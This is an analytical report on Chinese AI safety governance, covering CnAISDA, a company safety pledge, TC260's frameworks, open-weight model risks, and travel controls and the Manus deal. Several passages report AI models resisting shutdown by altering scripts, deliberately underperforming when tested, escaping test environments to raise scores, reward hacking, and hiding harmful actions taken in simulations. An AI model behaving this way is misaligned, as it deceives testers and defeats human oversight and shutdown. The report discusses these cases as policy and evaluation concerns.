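"Development" is in the name because Chinese policy pairs it with security almost everywhere, and a body devoted to safety alone would have looked unbalanced in China. The Chinese name puts development before safety, and the usual English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus in China. But the Tsinghua institute's English report on the launch used both orders, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign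 minister, called the body a "network" in English.

A similar difference appears in the document CnAISDA presented in Paris. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text asks for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. This may just be loose translation, but it is much easier to hold a company to a threshold than to a general call for warnings.

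### The founders' case for safety research

CnAISDA's advocates had unusually good access to the state. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, had received a public letter of praise from Xi. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the expert committee that published the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. Fu was one of the highest-ranking women in the foreign ministry's history. She has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, though she does not appear on its website.

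Several of them seem sincerely worried. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and would be eliminated if they did nothing. According to MIRI, he warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction.

In Paris the founders made a case that the state could accept more easily. Yao called international cooperation crucial and pointed to the growth of safety research in China. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said that attention to security creates good conditions for innovation and should not become an excuse to sacrifice development. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had argued much the same at Davos three weeks earlier, comparing safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. The comparison fits accidents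 that would discredit the whole industry. It fits less well when a test would delay a Chinese model while an American competitor goes ahead, which is the case that matters most to officials worried about competitiveness.

Fu spoke at a separate event in Paris. According to Concordia AI, she said China was concerned about the safety of AI applications already in use and about future risks at a time of "technological explosion". In an article for the *South China Morning Post* that week, she acknowledged that geopolitical tension was straining scientific cooperation but urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks anyway.

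Fu also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who had warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Her position also suited Chinese industry, since many leading open-source developers are Chinese. This doesn't make her argument wrong, but it helps explain why a former diplomat could argue for safety cooperation without seeming to side with foreign critics.

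CnAISDA's other attraction was that it gave China a voice abroad. The Paris document keeps the United Nations as the central platform, as Beijing prefers, and adds an active role for AI safety institutes. It also calls for the international community to keep abreast of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. In early 2025, that would have meant outsiders learning more about American models in particular. Chinese safety researchers could support this, and so could Chinese officials interested only in competition.

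Singer and colleagues add a domestic argument for safety research. A serious failure could happen first in a Chinese laboratory, and Chinese leaders may worry more about domestic models than about foreign ones, which internet controls keep most citizens from using. On this view, safety research protects the state from Chinese companies' mistakes, regardless of what the United States does.

### Staff, money and the power to test

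Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA started with no staff, research teams or budget of its own and still had none as of October 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

CnAISDA's lack of legal power over companies is less unusual. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cannot block a model's release either and relies on voluntary agreements with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But CAISI has its own evaluators, and those agreements let them test advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explained in mid-2026 that CnAISDA has neither its own evaluators nor such agreements.

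Some CnAISDA members test models. CAICT has evaluated AI systems since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks a model's answers for gender bias, violence and breaches of "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which Elmgren and Guest read as a possible sign of concern about losing control of AI. They think companies take part largely to show customers a good score. Early in 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

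Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further on frontier risks. In July 2025 it published tests of 18 leading models for dangers including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception of their developers. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so the two countries' evaluators were sharing methods without a formal agreement.

Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both CnAISDA members, contributed to a study of AI agents in simulated emergencies such as wars and pandemics. In 14,400 simulations with 12 models, many models took harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Xu Wei, a senior author, is listed as a leader on CnAISDA's website.

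None of this lets the members test a company's models without its consent. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so competitors would have good reason to object if it were put in charge of testing theirs. The CAC still holds most of the legal authority over public AI services.

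### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

In July 2025, CnAISDA held its first large event since its launch, a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI gathering. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAICT also released an updated version of a voluntary safety pledge by Chinese companies.

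At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". He was the first official to confirm this publicly. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's appearance is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. If they are right, CnAISDA's sponsor is an agency mainly concerned with economic growth.

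A year later, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting at the same conference, on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over systems working on long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking. He argued that safety needs open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). The meeting's other discussions remain private.

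The organisers said that CnAISDA would continue research on testing and help develop standards while "representing China" abroad. CnAISDA itself is not known to have published any model tests. Its best-known scientists also still work through other channels. Yao, for example, attended the fifth of the unofficial scientists' dialogues, held in London in April 2026 and described in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

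The state has not given CnAISDA a known formal mandate for domestic work, nor has it clearly given one to any other body. Asia Society concluded in mid-2026 that Beijing still lacked a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. TC260 organised the drafting of Framework 3.0 that year, though CnAISDA's members may well have contributed as individual institutions.

### Outside the network of institutes

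CnAISDA was launched three months after the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China was not a member.

Nobody involved has explained why. DigiChina recorded three theories circulating at the time: Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of creating an institute and then not being invited. The lack of an institute was at least part of the obstacle. CnAISDA filled that gap, but China is still not known to have joined.

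American policy soon made membership less likely. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfers with listed organisations. The list does not forbid scientific conversation, but its limits on technical AI work are unclear, and a cautious American researcher might stay away. Members of Congress also proposed restrictions on AI research with China. Both governments therefore worry about foreign influence, and CnAISDA's members have to satisfy both before they can run a joint test.

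Other governments have been more open. The British institute approached Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave. Both examples involve individual institutions, so a country does not necessarily need CnAISDA to cooperate with China on technical work, although the network is an obvious place to start.

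### A diplomatic body or a cautious trial?

Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions. CnAISDA's design supports this view. Its English-only website and Paris launch make sense for a body meant to deal with foreigners. The network also has no testers, so it put no burden on Chinese companies at a time when DeepSeek's success had made AI growth a priority.

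Alternatively, officials may be trying out an unfamiliar idea before committing money or authority to it. A platform abroad can also give CnAISDA's members more influence at home. Singer and colleagues cite the Politburo's April 2025 study session, where Xi called for risk warning and emergency response, as a sign that the group may be shaping the leadership's thinking. This evidence is weak, because the same ideas were already circulating in government without CnAISDA. The revised national emergency plan, which lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, came out only two weeks after CnAISDA's Paris launch, too soon to have resulted from it.

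Observers at the 2026 conference disagreed about how much had changed. Alvin Wang Graylin reported that contacts close to the regulators still understood safety as security and information control, and that companies largely did not treat loss of control over AI as a priority. Triolo saw a major evolution in thinking since Paris and an increasingly specialised group of safety institutions. Graylin and colleagues published both views side by side, and the two are compatible if the specialists' thinking has advanced faster than that of the officials and companies they advise. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* offers some support for this, describing a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

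CnAISDA's record so far fits the diplomatic reading better. In nearly two years it has held meetings and issued proposals, while the state has left domestic safety work to other bodies. Official talks with the United States could change CnAISDA's role, since American negotiators would need Chinese technical counterparts who can test models and speak with some authority. Asia Society thinks the talks may push Beijing to concentrate testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group real powers.

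## The company safety pledge and the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

CnAISDA has no authority over Chinese AI companies, but two documents set out what those companies should do about safety. In December 2024, 17 of the companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed a pledge to test their models and share safety research. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Neither document is legally binding. Both use the word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, and foreign analysts disagree about how closely the texts match Western concerns about catastrophic AI risks.

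### What the companies promised

The AI Industry Alliance, which organised the pledge, is part of CAICT, according to AI Frontiers. CAICT therefore has a role in both collecting the promises and testing some of the products.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contain six promises. Signatories agree to put a leader and a specialist team in charge of AI safety, and to test models before releasing or updating them. The testers should include red teams of experts who attack a model to find its faults. The companies also promise to protect their data, secure their computing systems, tell the public about their models' limits and risks, and pursue "frontier safety and security research".

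For large models, the testing promise gives priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. A hospital would want those results before buying a model, but they would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The pledge does not mention weapons or catastrophic harm. The closest it comes is in the research promise, which lists "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots alongside bias and discrimination.

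The companies promise to share their research findings with the public "transparently" and to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The pledge sets no deadline for publication and does not define "appropriate". A company could publish a paper on chatbot bias, keep the results of its cyberattack tests private and still claim to have kept the pledge.

AI Frontiers says the pledge closely mirrors the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The two are similar, but the Chinese pledge lacks the strongest Seoul commitment. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They also agreed to define which risks would be intolerable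 (MLex, 2025). The Chinese pledge calls only for "realistic safety risk baselines" and does not require a company to stop if a model crosses one.

Some Chinese companies have signed both the domestic pledge and the stricter Seoul commitments, although both are voluntary. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, and MLex reported that more Chinese companies had joined by February 2025.

### What the signatories have published

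In July 2025, seven months after signing the pledge, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed how they had carried it out. The companies described their own procedures, and such self-reports are weaker evidence than test results that outsiders can reproduce.

More specific safety measures appeared in 2026. Concordia AI reported in its autumn briefs that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that ByteDance, whose cloud subsidiary signed the pledge, had a new safety department. The briefs also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well without doing the task properly. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, limited offensive cyber uses. Moonshot is not among the original 17 signatories, so the pledge can't explain everything Chinese companies now do about safety. Commercial pressure and fear of regulation may explain more of it.

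Outside testers provide some of the information that companies leave out. In May 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring platform showed that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. Companies can also start disclosing less, as Z.ai did when it removed its public list of software vulnerabilities in favour of state databases.

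### Who wrote the framework, and its legal weight

The CAC guided the work on Framework 2.0. Its official announcement, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, names the national computer emergency response centre as the organiser and calls the framework a "technical document" of TC260. Research laboratories, universities and companies also contributed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei. Both companies had signed the pledge, and both helped write guidance that regulators may later apply to them.

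The framework has no penalties, but officials can still use it. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng called the 2026 version a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. According to OhmyNews, the framework is usually turned into national standards, then detailed rules for each industry, and finally companies' own procedures.

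The framework's guidance can become standards quickly. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance.

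Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is Chinese rather than foreign. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the United Nations meetings where China presented a different AI initiative. The standards that followed version 1.0 are also good evidence for their conclusion, since a purely diplomatic document would not have needed them. The framework does have an official English translation, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry cited version 3.0 as evidence of China's safeguards the day after its release.

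### Three versions in three years

TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. That version divided risks into inherent ones, such as biased algorithms, and application risks, such as deepfakes. Version 2.0 covers nearly 30 risks and added a category for derivative risks, which are AI's wider effects on jobs, education, energy use and society.

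| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Adds derivative risks | Same three, with separate entries for agents and robots |
| Grading | Idea of grading AI systems | Five levels of risk | Keeps grading and adds a risk management framework for agents |
| Loss of control | Self-aware AI as an extreme scenario | Human control at critical stages, with emergency shutdown | Models that refused shutdown or deceived testers |
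| Safety guidance | By type of organisation | By stage of an AI system's life | By stage of an AI system's life |

The five risk levels in version 2.0 run from "low" to "extremely serious", according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An AI agent that helps run a national power grid would presumably rank far above one that books restaurant tables. The framework leaves regulators in each industry to adapt the levels.

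Framework 2.0 warns that extremists could use AI to obtain nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge. Version 1.0 also mentioned weapons knowledge, but the newer text explains how the risk arises. Models absorb dangerous knowledge in training, and they can also find it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. To counter the risk, the framework proposes keeping sensitive material in these fields out of the training data.

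On loss of control, an appendix to version 2.0 says that people must keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the update had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

An off switch works only if the model does not interfere with it, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Other models deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports. This is a good practical argument for openness, because the committee could learn from these failures only after developers or researchers reported them.

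Version 3.0 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may lose control of where this leads. It calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks. The same opening passage makes promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), so Version 3.0 evidently does not treat these dangers as a reason to put safety first.

### Following one risk: a downloaded model

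The difficulty of turning these warnings into safeguards is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from such models. The framework warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". A criminal group could, for example, download a Chinese model and train it further to write malicious software. The framework also warns that flaws in a popular base model can spread to every product that other developers build on it.

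The only recommended countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from base models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this "unsatisfying", and it addresses only one of the two problems. Assessment would help a hospital that unknowingly builds on a flawed model, but it would not stop the criminal group, which wants a harmful model and has no reason to submit one for assessment.

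The framework's other tools don't help much either. Emergency shutdown, activity logs and the ability to return to an earlier version all depend on whoever runs the model, which in this case is the criminal group. Framework 3.0 acknowledges more openly that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the only proposed measure that still has an effect after someone downloads the model. It might work reasonably well for biological weapons, although a user could supply the missing documents later. It would work badly for malicious software, because a model that can write and repair ordinary programs can already do much of what writing malware requires.

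A useful assessment would therefore have to modify the model as criminals would. Before release, researchers would train a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, then measure how much it could help with a cyberattack. They would record how much data, money and skill this took, and repeat the test on popular modified versions. To check the training-data measure, they could train two small models, one with the sensitive material and one without, and compare what each could do after further training.

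Chinese testers are still some way from doing this routinely. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) that there was an urgent need for regular professional testing of safety guardrails and checks for hidden backdoors in open-source components. In a January 2026 report, CAICT said that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage and that safety testing was getting harder.

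### Who would see the results

The results would help defenders, but they would also show how to make a malicious model. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV that Framework 3.0's assessment system has three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. Under this system, the developer, its chosen tester and the CAC could all see at least some of the findings.

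Developers who build on the model also need the findings, but their access is less certain. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV that industry bodies could pass incident reports and "shareable" knowledge to users and security companies. He did not explain who would decide what was shareable. The public would depend on the companies' unenforceable promise to publish research and disclose risks.

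Foreign researchers have no clear role in this arrangement. Framework 2.0 supports countries sharing information about AI threats, but the Counter-Espionage Law makes it risky for a Chinese laboratory to send detailed attack logs abroad.

Keeping the results inside China would also achieve less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because foreign laboratories can download the model and test it themselves. Secrecy would then mainly keep the findings from Chinese developers and users who cannot run their own tests. It could still protect details of a new attack for a while, so delaying publication is easier to justify than banning it permanently.

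In July 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, called for measures that go further than the framework's remedy: testing models for dangerous abilities before release, then disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting major incidents and controlling modified versions. It said the proposals came from conversations with people in the industry, and they are not official policy. They would address the criminal group's case better than an assessment of inherited flaws would, and they raise the question of whether Beijing should limit the release of some models.

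### The standards that companies must meet

Companies have stronger reasons to follow the rules for launching a public chatbot than the framework. Those rules include a mandatory filing process that tests for unacceptable content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* compares this process to licensing.

A standard in force since November 2025 makes the requirements more precise. It names 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and information control. The list also includes risks that appear in foreign standards. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

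Later documents deal with accidents and AI agents. TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 explain how to classify and respond to AI security incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A separate revision added AI to the Cybersecurity Law but created no new binding duties for developers.

Regulators are also drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters in September 2026 that it would be the world's first. Framework 3.0 already recommends that agents have their own identities, only the permissions they need, and human approval for high-risk actions. If the new standard requires such measures, some protections against loss of control will become legally binding.

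### Do the shared words have the same meaning?

In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), a China Media Project interview, Matt Sheehan said that the party's use of "safety" had long been mostly about political control but was moving closer to the Western concern with catastrophic risk, with an "emerging area" of overlap. He also said that the CAC was still constantly testing models and changing its definition of unacceptable content every day or week.

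Scott Singer made a similar argument about the companies in a 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. He treated the December pledge as part of a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers that might lead to informal international rules.

Alex Colville, replying for the China Media Project, argues that this convergence is largely imagined. He interprets the pledge in light of the chatbot standard, which was already in preparation when the companies signed. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard. One of the bodies behind it also helped write a set of sample questions that treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Colville concludes that when the companies promise "safety and security", they probably mean a party-led system that puts political security first.

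He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave only general statements about the government's work, while Alibaba's named some programmes but also promoted official ones. The test was small, but it shows that political control affects the products of companies that signed the pledge. It cannot show whether those companies also test if their models help with biological weapons, since a developer can apply political controls and still run such tests.

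The pledge gives limited support to either side. It contains no list of forbidden political content, so Colville's political reading of it relies on the standard. But it never mentions catastrophic risk, and its testing priorities mostly concern reliability. Singer is right that Chinese and Western companies promise similar procedures, such as red-teaming, but the pledge is much weaker evidence that they are looking for the same dangers.

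Framework 2.0 fits Sheehan's argument better. Its passages on weapons, malicious models and human control are too specific to be censorship under another name, and version 3.0 goes further. Chinese experts outside TC260 have also examined these dangers. A March 2026 report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy is about terrorists and criminals misusing advanced AI. It followed discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

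The framework also supports Colville's point that the older meaning remains. Both Framework 2.0 and its successor include risks from illegal or harmful information, and Sheehan and Singer still expect control of political content to remain the top priority in binding regulation. A chatbot's political answers can already affect whether its developer may launch it in China, while the framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control have no comparable force.

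The two meanings also overlap in practice. Someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model may get both instructions for a cyberattack and answers that the party forbids. Taiwan's *United Daily News*, summarising reporting by the *New York Times*, said that Beijing worries about hackers and terrorists using open models and about the models escaping censorship. Officials who care about only one of these problems could still support the same research into safeguards that are hard to remove.

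Chinese policymakers therefore do now recognise the risks Sheehan describes, but the risks Colville describes are the ones companies have had to take most seriously. The mandatory standard for agents could narrow that gap, depending on what its tests measure. A requirement to show that an agent obeys a shutdown command would be a safety rule as researchers in London or San Francisco use the term, whatever the standard also says about content.

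## Travel approval for AI researchers and the Manus case

Engineers who could run such shutdown tests at China's leading AI companies may now need the state's permission to go abroad. Bloomberg reported this requirement in May 2026, citing unnamed people, and Beijing has not published it. The only published text is a regulation on exit bans, in force since 15 September 2026. It lets officials bar people who break technology rules from leaving the country, but it does not create a general requirement to ask for approval.

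| Date | Measure | People affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Reported May 2026 | Approval before foreign trips | Selected people at private AI firms | Press report, unnamed sources |
| Reported September 2026 | Approval for relatives' foreign trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Press report, unnamed sources |
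| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaches of technology rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |

### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) says officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that executives would be detained and used as bargaining chips. The fear of detention had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at America's request. *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* (Asia Business Daily) says people who did travel had to report in detail on their contacts when they returned.

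GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes this as a set of warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based. It was not a formal ban. Some private-sector engineers also had to tell the authorities about trips in advance, but they didn't necessarily need permission.

By May 2026, Chinese agencies had begun telling some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they needed approval before going abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. China has long controlled travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and prominent university researchers, but extending these controls to private companies was unusual.

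Officials reportedly choose people for the list by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer. A young engineer who knows how to train a frontier model could therefore be on it while a more senior manager is not. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list or which roles could be added. Bloomberg's sources did not name the agencies that grant approval, and the government has published no criteria, deadlines or means of appeal. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

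By September, spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed travel approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. The sources did not explain why relatives were included, but an executive whose family is still in China is less likely to stay abroad.

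Many outlets repeated the May report, but all relied on Bloomberg. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. The report is plausible because the restrictions would extend the 2025 advice and Bloomberg later added details about families, but it is much weaker evidence than a published rule.

### What the exit-ban regulation adds

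Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang signed the published regulation, which also covers tourist safety warnings and visa agents. Article 4 matters most to AI researchers. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security". Bans on the article's other grounds last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit.

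Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can skip this notice if giving it might affect national security, so a researcher could first learn of a ban at the border.

Specialists disagree about when Article 4 allows officials to ban people. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that it requires an actual violation and that officials may not ban people solely because of their job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-security organisation, reads it as a clear basis for banning anyone who may threaten national security, even without a breach of export rules. The wording better supports Song and Guan's reading, because it requires the danger to technological security to come from a breach.

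If they are right, the approval requirement that Bloomberg reported must have some other basis, since it depends on who people are and not on what they have done. Beijing has not said what that basis is, or what happens to someone on the list who travels without asking for approval.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would understand the regulation's scope only once officials had applied it (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The Japanese company TIMEWELL had found no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November.

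### How Manus left China and came back

The Manus case, the best-documented example of the Chinese government restricting AI founders' movements, began before the regulation existed. Manus is an AI agent that uses other companies' models to carry out tasks such as coding and market research. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022.

Manus launched in March 2025 and quickly became popular. A month later Benchmark, a Silicon Valley investor, led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million. The US Treasury then investigated whether the investment had broken American restrictions on funding sensitive Chinese technology. In July, Manus moved its headquarters and China-based staff to Singapore and cut dozens of jobs.

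*China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the move helped Manus avoid both American and Chinese restrictions. American rules limited investment in Chinese AI companies, while Chinese rules limited start-ups' ability to send technology and capital abroad. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to press reports. Meta promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership.

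China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the deal with other departments, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China while they investigated. Beijing did not publicly confirm the ban.

On 27 April, the foreign investment review office of China's economic planning agency, the NDRC, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to reverse it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had fully complied with the law.

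Manus was by then a Singaporean company, which posed a legal difficulty. Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted that the announcement did not explain why China had jurisdiction. The order refers to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which the law firm O'Melveny takes as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the original Chinese business.

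Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Meta-Manus deal*. Zhou argues that moving the headquarters did not put the company beyond review, because its technology, founders and engineering skills still had close ties to China. Zhou thinks officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled people to an American competitor, and saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. This is an informed guess, but it fits the conditions Beijing reportedly set.

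Besides requiring the return of the shares, Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again.

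The founders could also travel again. They appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* cited an unnamed person who said the authorities had lifted the travel restrictions on both men.

In October, Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Another unnamed source told Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and other investors had bought back Meta's shares, leaving mainly Chinese owners. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society pointed out that a $4 billion paper valuation is not comparable with a $2 billion cash sale. Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, called the outcome less a rebirth than a restructuring that tied Manus more closely to Beijing.

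### Checks on American money

The Manus deal also affected companies that had not tried to leave. Three days before the April order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private firms, including the large-model developers Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government approved it. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, should not let existing shareholders sell shares to American investors without permission.

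The unnamed sources said the policy stemmed from the Manus deal and was meant to keep American investors from taking stakes in sensitive fields. They said the travel requirement was not necessarily linked to Manus. Reuters could not immediately verify the investment report either, and the NDRC did not comment.

The United States also limits investment in Chinese AI, so Beijing's checks partly mirror American policy. But for years China had encouraged its start-ups to seek foreign investors, and much of the venture capital that built its technology industry came from American pension funds and endowments. Restricting that money hurts Chinese AI companies, which suggests that officials were willing to give up some competitiveness to keep control of the technology.

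### Do the travel controls protect China's lead?

The government reportedly worries about leaks, poaching and detention abroad. Travel approval works best against poaching, because a foreign company that wants to hire a whole team has to get the people out of China, and officials who must approve each trip can delay them.

Requiring travel approval does less to stop leaks, because an engineer can pass on a training method from home, although some practical knowledge is hard to convey without working together in person. The fear of detention is reasonable given what happened to Meng, but the risk is mainly in the United States and countries that might extradite people there. Travel advice about those countries would cover most of the danger, whereas the 2026 requirement reportedly applies to foreign travel in general.

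The controls could also drive away people they are meant to keep in China. Bloomberg warned that they might make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and retain staff, and that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and emigrating earlier in their careers. For example, a student who expects to lose the freedom to travel after joining DeepSeek has a good reason to take a job in California first.

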